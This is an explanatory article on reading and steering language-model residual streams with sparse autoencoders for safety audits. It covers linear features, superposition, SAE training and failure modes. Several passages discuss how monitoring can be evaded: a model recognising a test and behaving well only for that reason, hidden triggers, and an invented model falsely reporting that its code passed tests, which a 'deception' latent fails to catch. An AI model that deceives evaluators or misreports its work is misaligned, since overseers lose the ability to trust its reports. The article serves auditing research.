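# Reading and steering a language model's residual stream for safety

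## The residual stream and what its vectors carry

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers with much the same design. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers have no other way to pass results to later layers, so researchers who want to know what a model has computed before it writes a word usually look there first.

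Safety researchers read these vectors to find out whether the model represents something of interest, such as that a request is harmful or that the conversation looks like a test. They also change the vectors during a run to see whether the model behaves differently. Both practices depend on a simple picture of how a vector stores information. Parts of that picture have good support, but it has known exceptions, and its best-known theory covers less than people cite it for.

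### One token on its way through the model

When a model processes the prompt "Long live the", it looks up the last token, "the", in a table learned in training. The table gives every token in the model's vocabulary a starting vector, called the embedding. At this point the vector for "the" is the same as in any other sentence, apart from information about position that some models add. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

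The vector then passes through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work side by side. A head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the present one, and this is how "the" comes to carry the fact that "Long live" stood before it. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again to get back to the original length. The units in the middle of that calculation are the neurons. If h(l) is the vector as it enters layer l, then

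h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The MLP works on the vector after attention has added to it. Both attention and the MLP rescale the vector before using it, a step called layer normalization that the equation omits.

The unembedding step follows the last layer. Every token in the vocabulary has a second vector for this step, and the model takes the dot product of each one with the final h, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. This gives one score per possible next token, about 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA-2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For "Long live the", the most likely next word is "king".

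*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper from which much of this vocabulary comes, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that "doesn't do any processing itself". The attention and MLP layers do the computation. They read from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix of weights, and write to it by adding a vector. At any depth, h is the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. What a layer writes therefore stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing space for reuse.

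An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. Any information the earlier neurons pass to the later ones has to fit in those dimensions.

The 2021 analysis dealt with toy models of at most two layers and without MLPs. That limits its findings about particular circuits, but the additive equation is a matter of how engineers build transformers, and it holds for large ones too. Or it did until recently. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with a wider residual stream, in which each token has several parallel vectors. Stack them as the rows of a matrix X, and the update becomes

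X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where F is an attention or MLP layer, A blends the parallel vectors into the one vector that F takes as input, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes them with each other. DeepSeek constrains B so that its rows and columns each sum to one. It follows that the mixing leaves the sum of the parallel vectors unchanged, and that this sum still grows by plain addition. But a layer reads its own blend of the vectors, which need not match their sum. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a causal study of such models, points out. Almost every result on reading and steering concerns the older design.

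### What one vector leaves out

An activation vector is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. A 50-layer model processing a 1,000-token document produces about 50,000 of them. A researcher who inspects only one has to choose the token and layer carefully.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". The model produces its answer at the last token, so it needs the starting day there. Their experiments showed that this information stayed at the "Monday" token through the early layers, and that attention copied it to the last token only at around layers 15 to 17. Someone who looked only at the last token in layer 10 would not have found the starting day and might have concluded that the model had not represented it.

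The vector also does not record how its contents got there. An attention head computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and separately computes what it takes from them, but it adds only the result to the stream. Nor does h contain the model's weights, which determine what the later layers will do with it, so the same vector could lead to different answers in two models.

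### Directions and features

Researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in the individual entries of h, because the entries depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, every entry would change but the model would behave identically. (This is not true of neurons, because each neuron's own nonlinear function ties it to a particular axis.) A direction is a vector of length one, and the amount of it in h is the dot product of the two.

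Researchers hope to find a feature along a direction. A feature is a property of the text or situation that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the term. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled for a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

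The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of it. The first is that pairs of words which differ in one concept all differ in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that you can measure how likely a concept is with a weighted sum of the entries of h. The third is that you can intervene by adding a vector that changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone. Park and colleagues proved that the three are equivalent under their assumptions.

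They then tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical (singular and plural, verb and past tense) and some about meaning or language. For each concept, they took the differences between the output vectors of its word pairs and compared each difference with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up with that average better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They also added increasing amounts of the male-to-female direction to the final vector for "Long live the". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was the most probable next word, and by 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

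This is good evidence about the last vector before the unembedding, which is the vector the mathematics describes. Most safety work reads and steers in the middle layers, which the paper does not address. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that studies keep reporting the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. The theory also implies that training fixes the scores that come out of the unembedding but not the angles between concept directions. Stretching the space of output vectors and compensating in the space of final activation vectors changes those angles while leaving every score the same. Whether two concepts count as "nearly the same direction" or "unrelated" therefore depends on a choice of measure that training does not determine.

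The hypothesis is also hard to refute as a general statement. A single counterexample would refute it if it means that all features are directions, but none could if it means only that some are. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and they give an example that shows why. Researchers trained probes (small classifiers that take activation vectors as input) on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. The probes told black discs from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99 per cent when classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose disc was on each square rather than by its colour, which the researchers had not thought of at first.

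The survey also distinguishes between a feature being decodable, meaning that a linear function of h recovers it, and the model using that feature, meaning that changing it in h changes the output accordingly. A successful probe shows only that the feature is decodable.

### Days of the week

Days of the week and months of the year are the best-known exceptions to the idea that each feature has one direction. Engels and colleagues found that, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activation vectors for the seven days lie around a circle in the order of the week, and those for the months form a similar circle in calendar order. Representing each circle takes two directions, and their tests indicated that it does not split into two independent features. They call such a feature linear in the sense that a small flat subspace contains it, but non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than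 one dimension.

Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers overwrote the position on it with that of a different day and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. The answers shifted towards the new day, and in early layers this worked almost as well as swapping in the entire vector from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a tidy representation doesn't guarantee that the model can use it for a given task.

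Engels and colleagues also thought the circle might be continuous, since "very late on Monday" landed a little nearer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and mostly rejected it. When they moved the vector around the circle at an even pace in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. Times of day shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the vector along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour. Steering in a late layer gave smoother changes, so the result may depend on the layer. Still, the model's vectors do not seem to fall normally in the gaps between days, so a researcher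 who moves a vector there cannot assume that it means "halfway to Tuesday".

### More features than dimensions

A vector with d entries can hold only d features if their directions are all at right angles, but models seem to need more. One sign is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, though the extent of this was disputed in 2026. They explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream.

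A small case shows the price. Let h have two entries, and let there be three features: the text is in French, it contains computer code, it names a weekday. Spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- weekday: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. In this example, each feature present adds its direction to h once, and we read all three features by taking the dot product of h with each direction.

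| The text contains | h | French reading | Code reading | Weekday reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the text has neither code nor a weekday, so the correct readings for both would be 0. The −0.5 is interference from the French feature. A feature cannot be present in a negative amount, so a simple fix is to count every negative reading as zero. Many neural networks contain a function that does this, the ReLU. In the second row, the fix still picks out the right features, but at half their true strength. In the third row, it doesn't help, because the vector for a text with all three features is identical to the vector for a text with none.

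So overlap is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and their dot product is +0.31, so a single feature produces false positive readings on two others, which zeroing negative readings does not remove. In a real model, a faint reading on a direction labelled "deception" could come entirely from another feature with a nearby direction.

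This trade-off improves greatly with more dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) requires both that the model store features linearly and that a linear function be able to recover them. Even then, the number of features that fit can be exponential in the number of neurons. This result doesn't establish how much of that capacity a trained model uses. Superposition has been demonstrated in small models but remains a hypothesis about language models, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear which of its results generalize to real networks.

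### Why look inside at all

Reading an activation vector requires access that most people do not have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations and retrain the model. The paper uses "grey-box" for partial views, such as activations alone, but researchers commonly call any method that uses a model's internals white-box.

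Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, is a black-box method. The model produces this text one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in the architecture forces the text to include everything that the activation vectors carry.

There is a serious case for examining only a model's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest kind of access to a trained model but also as the indispensable minimum, because it shows how the system really behaves. Outputs are what users get, whereas a reading of h needs an interpretation, which can be wrong in all the ways described above.

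Very different internal states can produce the same outputs, and a model may represent something that it does not write. It could register that a conversation is a test and behave well for that reason, without mentioning the test in its answer or its chain of thought. On the test, it would be indistinguishable from a model that always behaves well. Casper and colleagues describe a version of the problem that does not require deception by the model. A developer who knows what the auditors will ask can adjust the model's answers to those questions without changing the flawed reasoning behind them. Auditors also cannot try every input, so even extensive ordinary testing can miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger. If the residual stream carries a trace of the test, the flaw or the trigger, a method that reads the stream may find it when the text shows no sign of it.

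## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into parts

Under superposition, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large, unknown set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues treated finding these directions as sparse dictionary learning, the known mathematical problem of recovering unknown directions from many vectors that are each a sum of a few of them. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

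Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, has one dictionary direction. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may not match a feature that the language model represents.

### Training an SAE

1. Choose one layer of the language model, run a large amount of text through the model, and save h for every token.
2. Encode each vector: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. For each latent, the SAE takes the dot product of its row with h, adds the latent's bias (a learned number), and replaces a negative result with zero. A latent is active on a token if its entry in z is above zero.
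3. Decode: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction. The SAE multiplies the direction of each active latent by its value in z, then adds up the results and a constant vector, b_dec. The sum, ĥ, is the reconstruction of h.
4. Compute the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), and adjust both matrices and both biases slightly to reduce it.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat over millions or billions of vectors. The language model itself does not change.

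The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 sparsity penalty, whose weight, λ, the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than h has entries could copy h perfectly by using many latents at once, and its directions would be uninformative. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by keeping every dictionary vector at length one.

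An SAE is trained without labels, so it can find properties that nobody thought to look for. Its accuracy still depends on the text used to train it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) found that SAEs trained only on a chat model's replies had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages as on replies.

### Five latents in three dimensions

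Suppose that h = (2, 1, −1) and the SAE has five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, let b_dec be zero and let each encoder row be the same as its latent's dictionary direction, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with h | Bias | Value in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
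| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Latent 2 shows why the biases are useful. Its dot product of 1.0 is mostly interference, since its direction overlaps with that of latent 4, which accounts for 0.84 of it. A large negative bias keeps latent 2 at zero. Latents 1 and 4 are active, and the reconstruction is

ĥ = 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) = (1.8, 0.72, −0.96)

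The error is h − ĥ = (0.2, 0.28, −0.04). Its squared length is 0.12, which is 2 per cent of the squared length of h.

Researchers who ablate a latent often keep this leftover. As *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes, they usually subtract the latent's contribution from the original h rather than from ĥ. To ablate latent 4 here, we subtract 1.2 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) from h and get (2, 0.28, −0.04). Later layers can still use anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

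### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

If latents 1 and 4 had kept their full dot products, 2.0 and 1.4, the squared error of the reconstruction above would have been 0.04 instead of 0.12. But the L1 penalty grows with the latents' values. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.40 at the full values and 0.12 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.32 at the smaller ones. Training therefore pushes the values of active latents below those that would reconstruct h best, an effect called shrinkage.

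In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took trained SAEs, kept the same latents active on each token, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the SAE's own.

L1 also controls the number of active latents only indirectly. Researchers want to limit the number of non-zero entries in z, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use L1 as a smooth substitute and have to try several values of its weight, λ, to get the number of active latents they want.

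Gao and colleagues used a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the reconstruction error, with no penalty. With k = 2, our example would keep latents 1 and 4 at their full values. TopK reconstructed activation vectors better than L1 training at the same number of active latents, and the gap grew with the size of the SAE. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however complicated its context is. A later version, BatchTopK, lets the number vary between tokens and holds only the average over a batch constant.

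*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, applied JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. In our example, a threshold of 1.2 for every latent would give the same result as TopK, but on another token more or fewer latents could pass. Training penalizes the number of active latents directly. Because the jump at each threshold makes the true slope useless for training the thresholds, the method uses straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate slope. At a given level of sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the vectors of Gemma 2 9B more accurately than the alternatives, including TopK.

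McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call that advantage slight, but chose JumpReLU for a large set of SAEs partly because it is easy to adjust. They penalized the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and also penalized latents that were active too often. When the second penalty was strong, no latent was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

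### How good is the copy?

Researchers report four numbers for most SAEs, including L0 and variance explained. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, which is 2 in the example and between 10 and 150 in *Gemma Scope 2*. Variance explained measures how much smaller the SAE's squared reconstruction error is than the squared error from always guessing the average activation vector. If the SAE's error is a tenth as large, it explains 90 per cent of the variance. Raising L0 improves the reconstruction, so variance explained means little unless L0 is reported too.

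A small error can still matter a great deal to the model if it falls in a direction that later layers use. For this reason, researchers also replace h with ĥ during a run, let the later layers continue from there, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 25 is the uncertainty of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.)

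Such results can look good or bad depending on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from their largest SAE into GPT-4, the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing budget. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss with the rise from setting h to zero. Setting h to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10 per cent figure is more informative. It means that ĥ was missing much of what GPT-4 had gained from the other 90 per cent of its training.

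The fourth number is the share of dead latents. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste computation and make the dictionary smaller in practice than its stated size. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million latents for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of them were alive. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments at OpenAI, up to 90 per cent of latents died when the researchers took no precautions. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by starting training with the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to predict the leftover error.

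None of these numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent by giving each vector its own direction, but nobody would learn anything from it. McDougall and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Where the names come from

A trained SAE is a set of numbered directions. To interpret a latent, a researcher looks for the passages on which its value is highest. For latent 556 in one of Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, those passages contained apostrophes. Ablating the latent mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, which makes sense because "s" often follows an apostrophe. The latent did not respond to every apostrophe, and other latents responded to those in words such as "I'll" and "don't".

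A million latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They recorded each latent's value on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and wrote a description of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then received the description and ten new fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random, and predicted the latent's value on each token. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

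The first five latents in one dictionary show the range:

| Description by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The second description reads as well as the others but predicts nothing. On average, the latents still scored well above the individual entries of h, random directions and directions from older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores were also much lower when all the test fragments were random.

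In a simpler test by McDougall and colleagues, a language model sees passages that activate a latent and passages that don't, then writes a description of the latent. It then has to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a shuffled list. Latents that were active less often tended to score slightly better.

Both methods can reward a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score, even though most uses of the word did not activate the neuron. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Descriptions based on a latent's highest values can also misrepresent its more common low values. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of the best-known latent, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which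 is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

### From Pythia to Kimi K2

Cunningham and colleagues trained some of the first SAEs for language models on 5 to 50 million vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU. A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a one-layer transformer. They applied the SAE to the transformer's 512 neurons instead of the residual stream, and it split them into more than 4,000 latents by Anthropic's count.

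It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model until Templeton and colleagues tried it on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports latents that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. The error fell steadily as they added latents, but larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their curves also fitted the results better when they assumed a minimum error that no number of latents would remove. This may be because part of h is noise, or has a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

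Only a few companies could afford SAEs on this scale, so Google DeepMind began releasing them for free. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with versions adapted to the chat models. It also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer instead of reconstructing h. By then, the team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

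OpenAI also continued to use SAEs in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers trained one on 136 billion tokens from the base version of GPT-4o, with 64 active latents per token, then applied it to further-trained versions of the model.

The largest language model that an SAE has been trained on so far is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the company's 2026 run. Most of the work was in collecting activation vectors fast enough. Goodfire modified a program that normally serves models to users so that it saved the residual stream at one layer as text passed through. Ten machines, each with eight processors, handled 3 billion tokens in six hours, and the compressed vectors took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on them and used its latents to steer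 the model's chain of thought. The run shows that training an SAE on a model this large is practical, but Goodfire did not publish the dictionary size, the L0 or any measure of reconstruction, so readers can't judge how good the SAE is.

| Source | Language model | Latents in the largest SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | up to 8 per dimension of h |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | one-layer transformer | over 4,000 |
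| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.1 million |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27B | about 1 million |
| Goodfire, 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | not published |

Since 2024, SAE projects have covered more layers and larger models rather than using larger dictionaries, and many researchers now download a ready-made SAE of modest size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, from October 2026, uses SAEs with about 32,000 latents for both GPT-2 and Llama. This gives 43 latents per dimension of h for GPT-2 and 8 for Llama.

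### Averaging over a whole turn

An SAE with an L0 of 128 produces 128 active latents for every token, or 64,000 for a reply of 500 tokens. Many of them track grammar or particular words. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* names these as the two practical obstacles to studying long transcripts with SAEs, and proposes averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and training the SAE on the averages. The average has the same number of entries as h, so the rest of the method stays the same. Averaging largely cancels out details that differ from token to token and keeps anything present throughout the turn.

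Der and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 latents in each SAE. In one conversation, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. The most active latents of an ordinary, per-token SAE were about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example because the contrast was clear, so it doesn't show how well the method usually works.

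For a fairer comparison, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 summaries of 2,000 turns, each with two lists of latent descriptions, one turn-averaged and one per-token. Sonnet chose the turn-averaged list as more complete in 79.7 per cent of comparisons. This result depends on how the researchers set up the judge. When they supplied the first words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, its choices were no better than chance. Three other set-ups favoured turn-averaged latents, by margins from 68 to 84 per cent. Language models also wrote all the descriptions and summaries, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

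Per-token SAEs were better when the details mattered. Given a list of descriptions and ten turns, the judge found the right turn 95.0 per cent of the time with per-token latents and 73.9 per cent with turn-averaged ones. The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed single tokens less accurately than a guess of zero would have. Its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the vectors, compared with 0.16 times for the per-token SAE. An auditor looking for something the model represents at only a few tokens of a long reply has reason to prefer per-token latents, because averaging dilutes a brief signal.

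The researchers also built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent influences latents in later layers. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers starts from about 5,000 turn-averaged latents, compared with 128,000 per-token latents. The smaller graph was less accurate: when the researchers changed the residual stream along a latent's direction and measured the effect on later latents, the per-token graphs best predicted the ranking of the effects.

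The nested SAE is a compromise that trains half of its latents to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them together to reconstruct each token. It reconstructed nearly as well as both specialized SAEs, and its graphs accounted for more of the model's computation than the graphs from either one. But it described whole turns less completely than the turn-averaged SAE, which has twice as many latents for that purpose.

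## Where dictionary readings go wrong

An SAE turns an activation vector into a short list of latents, most of them labeled in plain words. This list is an unreliable inventory of what the model represents, because the SAE may have no latent for something in the vector, and a latent may fail to activate on cases that its label covers. A second SAE trained on the same vectors may also produce a different list. The usual quality scores detect few of these problems, and SAEs with random parts can score nearly as well as properly trained ones.

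### What the reconstruction leaves out

Ignoring the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, would do little harm if it were just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it has structure, using ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict the error vector from h with a linear map, which multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant. Such a map can't predict noise unrelated to h, but it can predict error that consists of parts of h the SAE missed. For example, if an SAE has no latent for French, its error on French text contains the French part of h, which a matrix can pick out.

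The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict. Large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones.

In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the remainder stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues took this to mean that larger SAEs pick up features that smaller ones miss, and that the remainder may not be a sum of feature directions. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the remainder, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but small.

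Later layers use both parts of the error. Adding either part back to ĥ during a run improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. So a property an auditor is looking for could be in the error and affect the output without activating any latent. The experiments don't show that this has happened with a property relevant to safety.

Better methods have recovered only a little of the error so far. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, which cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the constant part almost unchanged. SAEs at earlier points in the same model predicted at most about 10 per cent of the total error. Researchers can avoid damaging the run by leaving the error in place when they ablate a latent, but they still have no labels for what the error contains.

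### A deception latent that misses one kind of lie

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Someone who wants to find all words starting with the letter can use both.

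Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent still exists, but it doesn't activate on cases that a narrower latent now covers. An invented model helps show why training produces this. The model represents lying along the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the lie is a false report that its code passed the tests. An ordinary lie gives h = (1, 0), and a false test report gives h = (1, 1).

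An SAE with one latent for each direction would need both latents at a value of 1 to reconstruct (1, 1) on a false test report, so the L1 penalty would be 2λ. If the second latent instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct (1, 1) by itself at a value of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The deception latent then has to be zero on false test reports. Its encoder can learn this with the row (1, −1), which has a dot product of zero with (1, 1).

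| Statement | h | "Deception" latent | "False test report" latent | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| False test report | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

The reconstruction is perfect in both rows. The dictionary direction of the deception latent is still exactly (1, 0), so an auditor who compared it with a known direction for lying would find nothing wrong, because the gap is in the encoder. TopK and JumpReLU have the same incentive for absorption, since it reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

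Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in a small experiment with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only together with another, the SAE learned a latent for the general feature that didn't fire when the narrow feature was present, and a latent for the narrow feature that combined both directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss when features form such a hierarchy.

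They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the right answer is known for every word. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short". Latent 1085 was active on "short" and its variants instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount.

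Ablating latent 1085 on "short" impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the "starts with S" component was removed from latent 1085's direction, ablating the latent had no significant effect. Latent 1085 was therefore supplying the first-letter information that latent 6510 should have supplied.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. However, they measured absorption on spelling, and the rate for something like deception could be higher or lower.

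The main attempt to prevent absorption during training is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries. The first group of latents has to reconstruct h on its own, a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. If the deception latent is in the first group and the false-test-report latent is not, training pushes the deception latent to stay active on every kind of lie. In the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption among the seven designs compared, although their reconstructions were slightly worse.

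### Why top activations cannot reveal the gap

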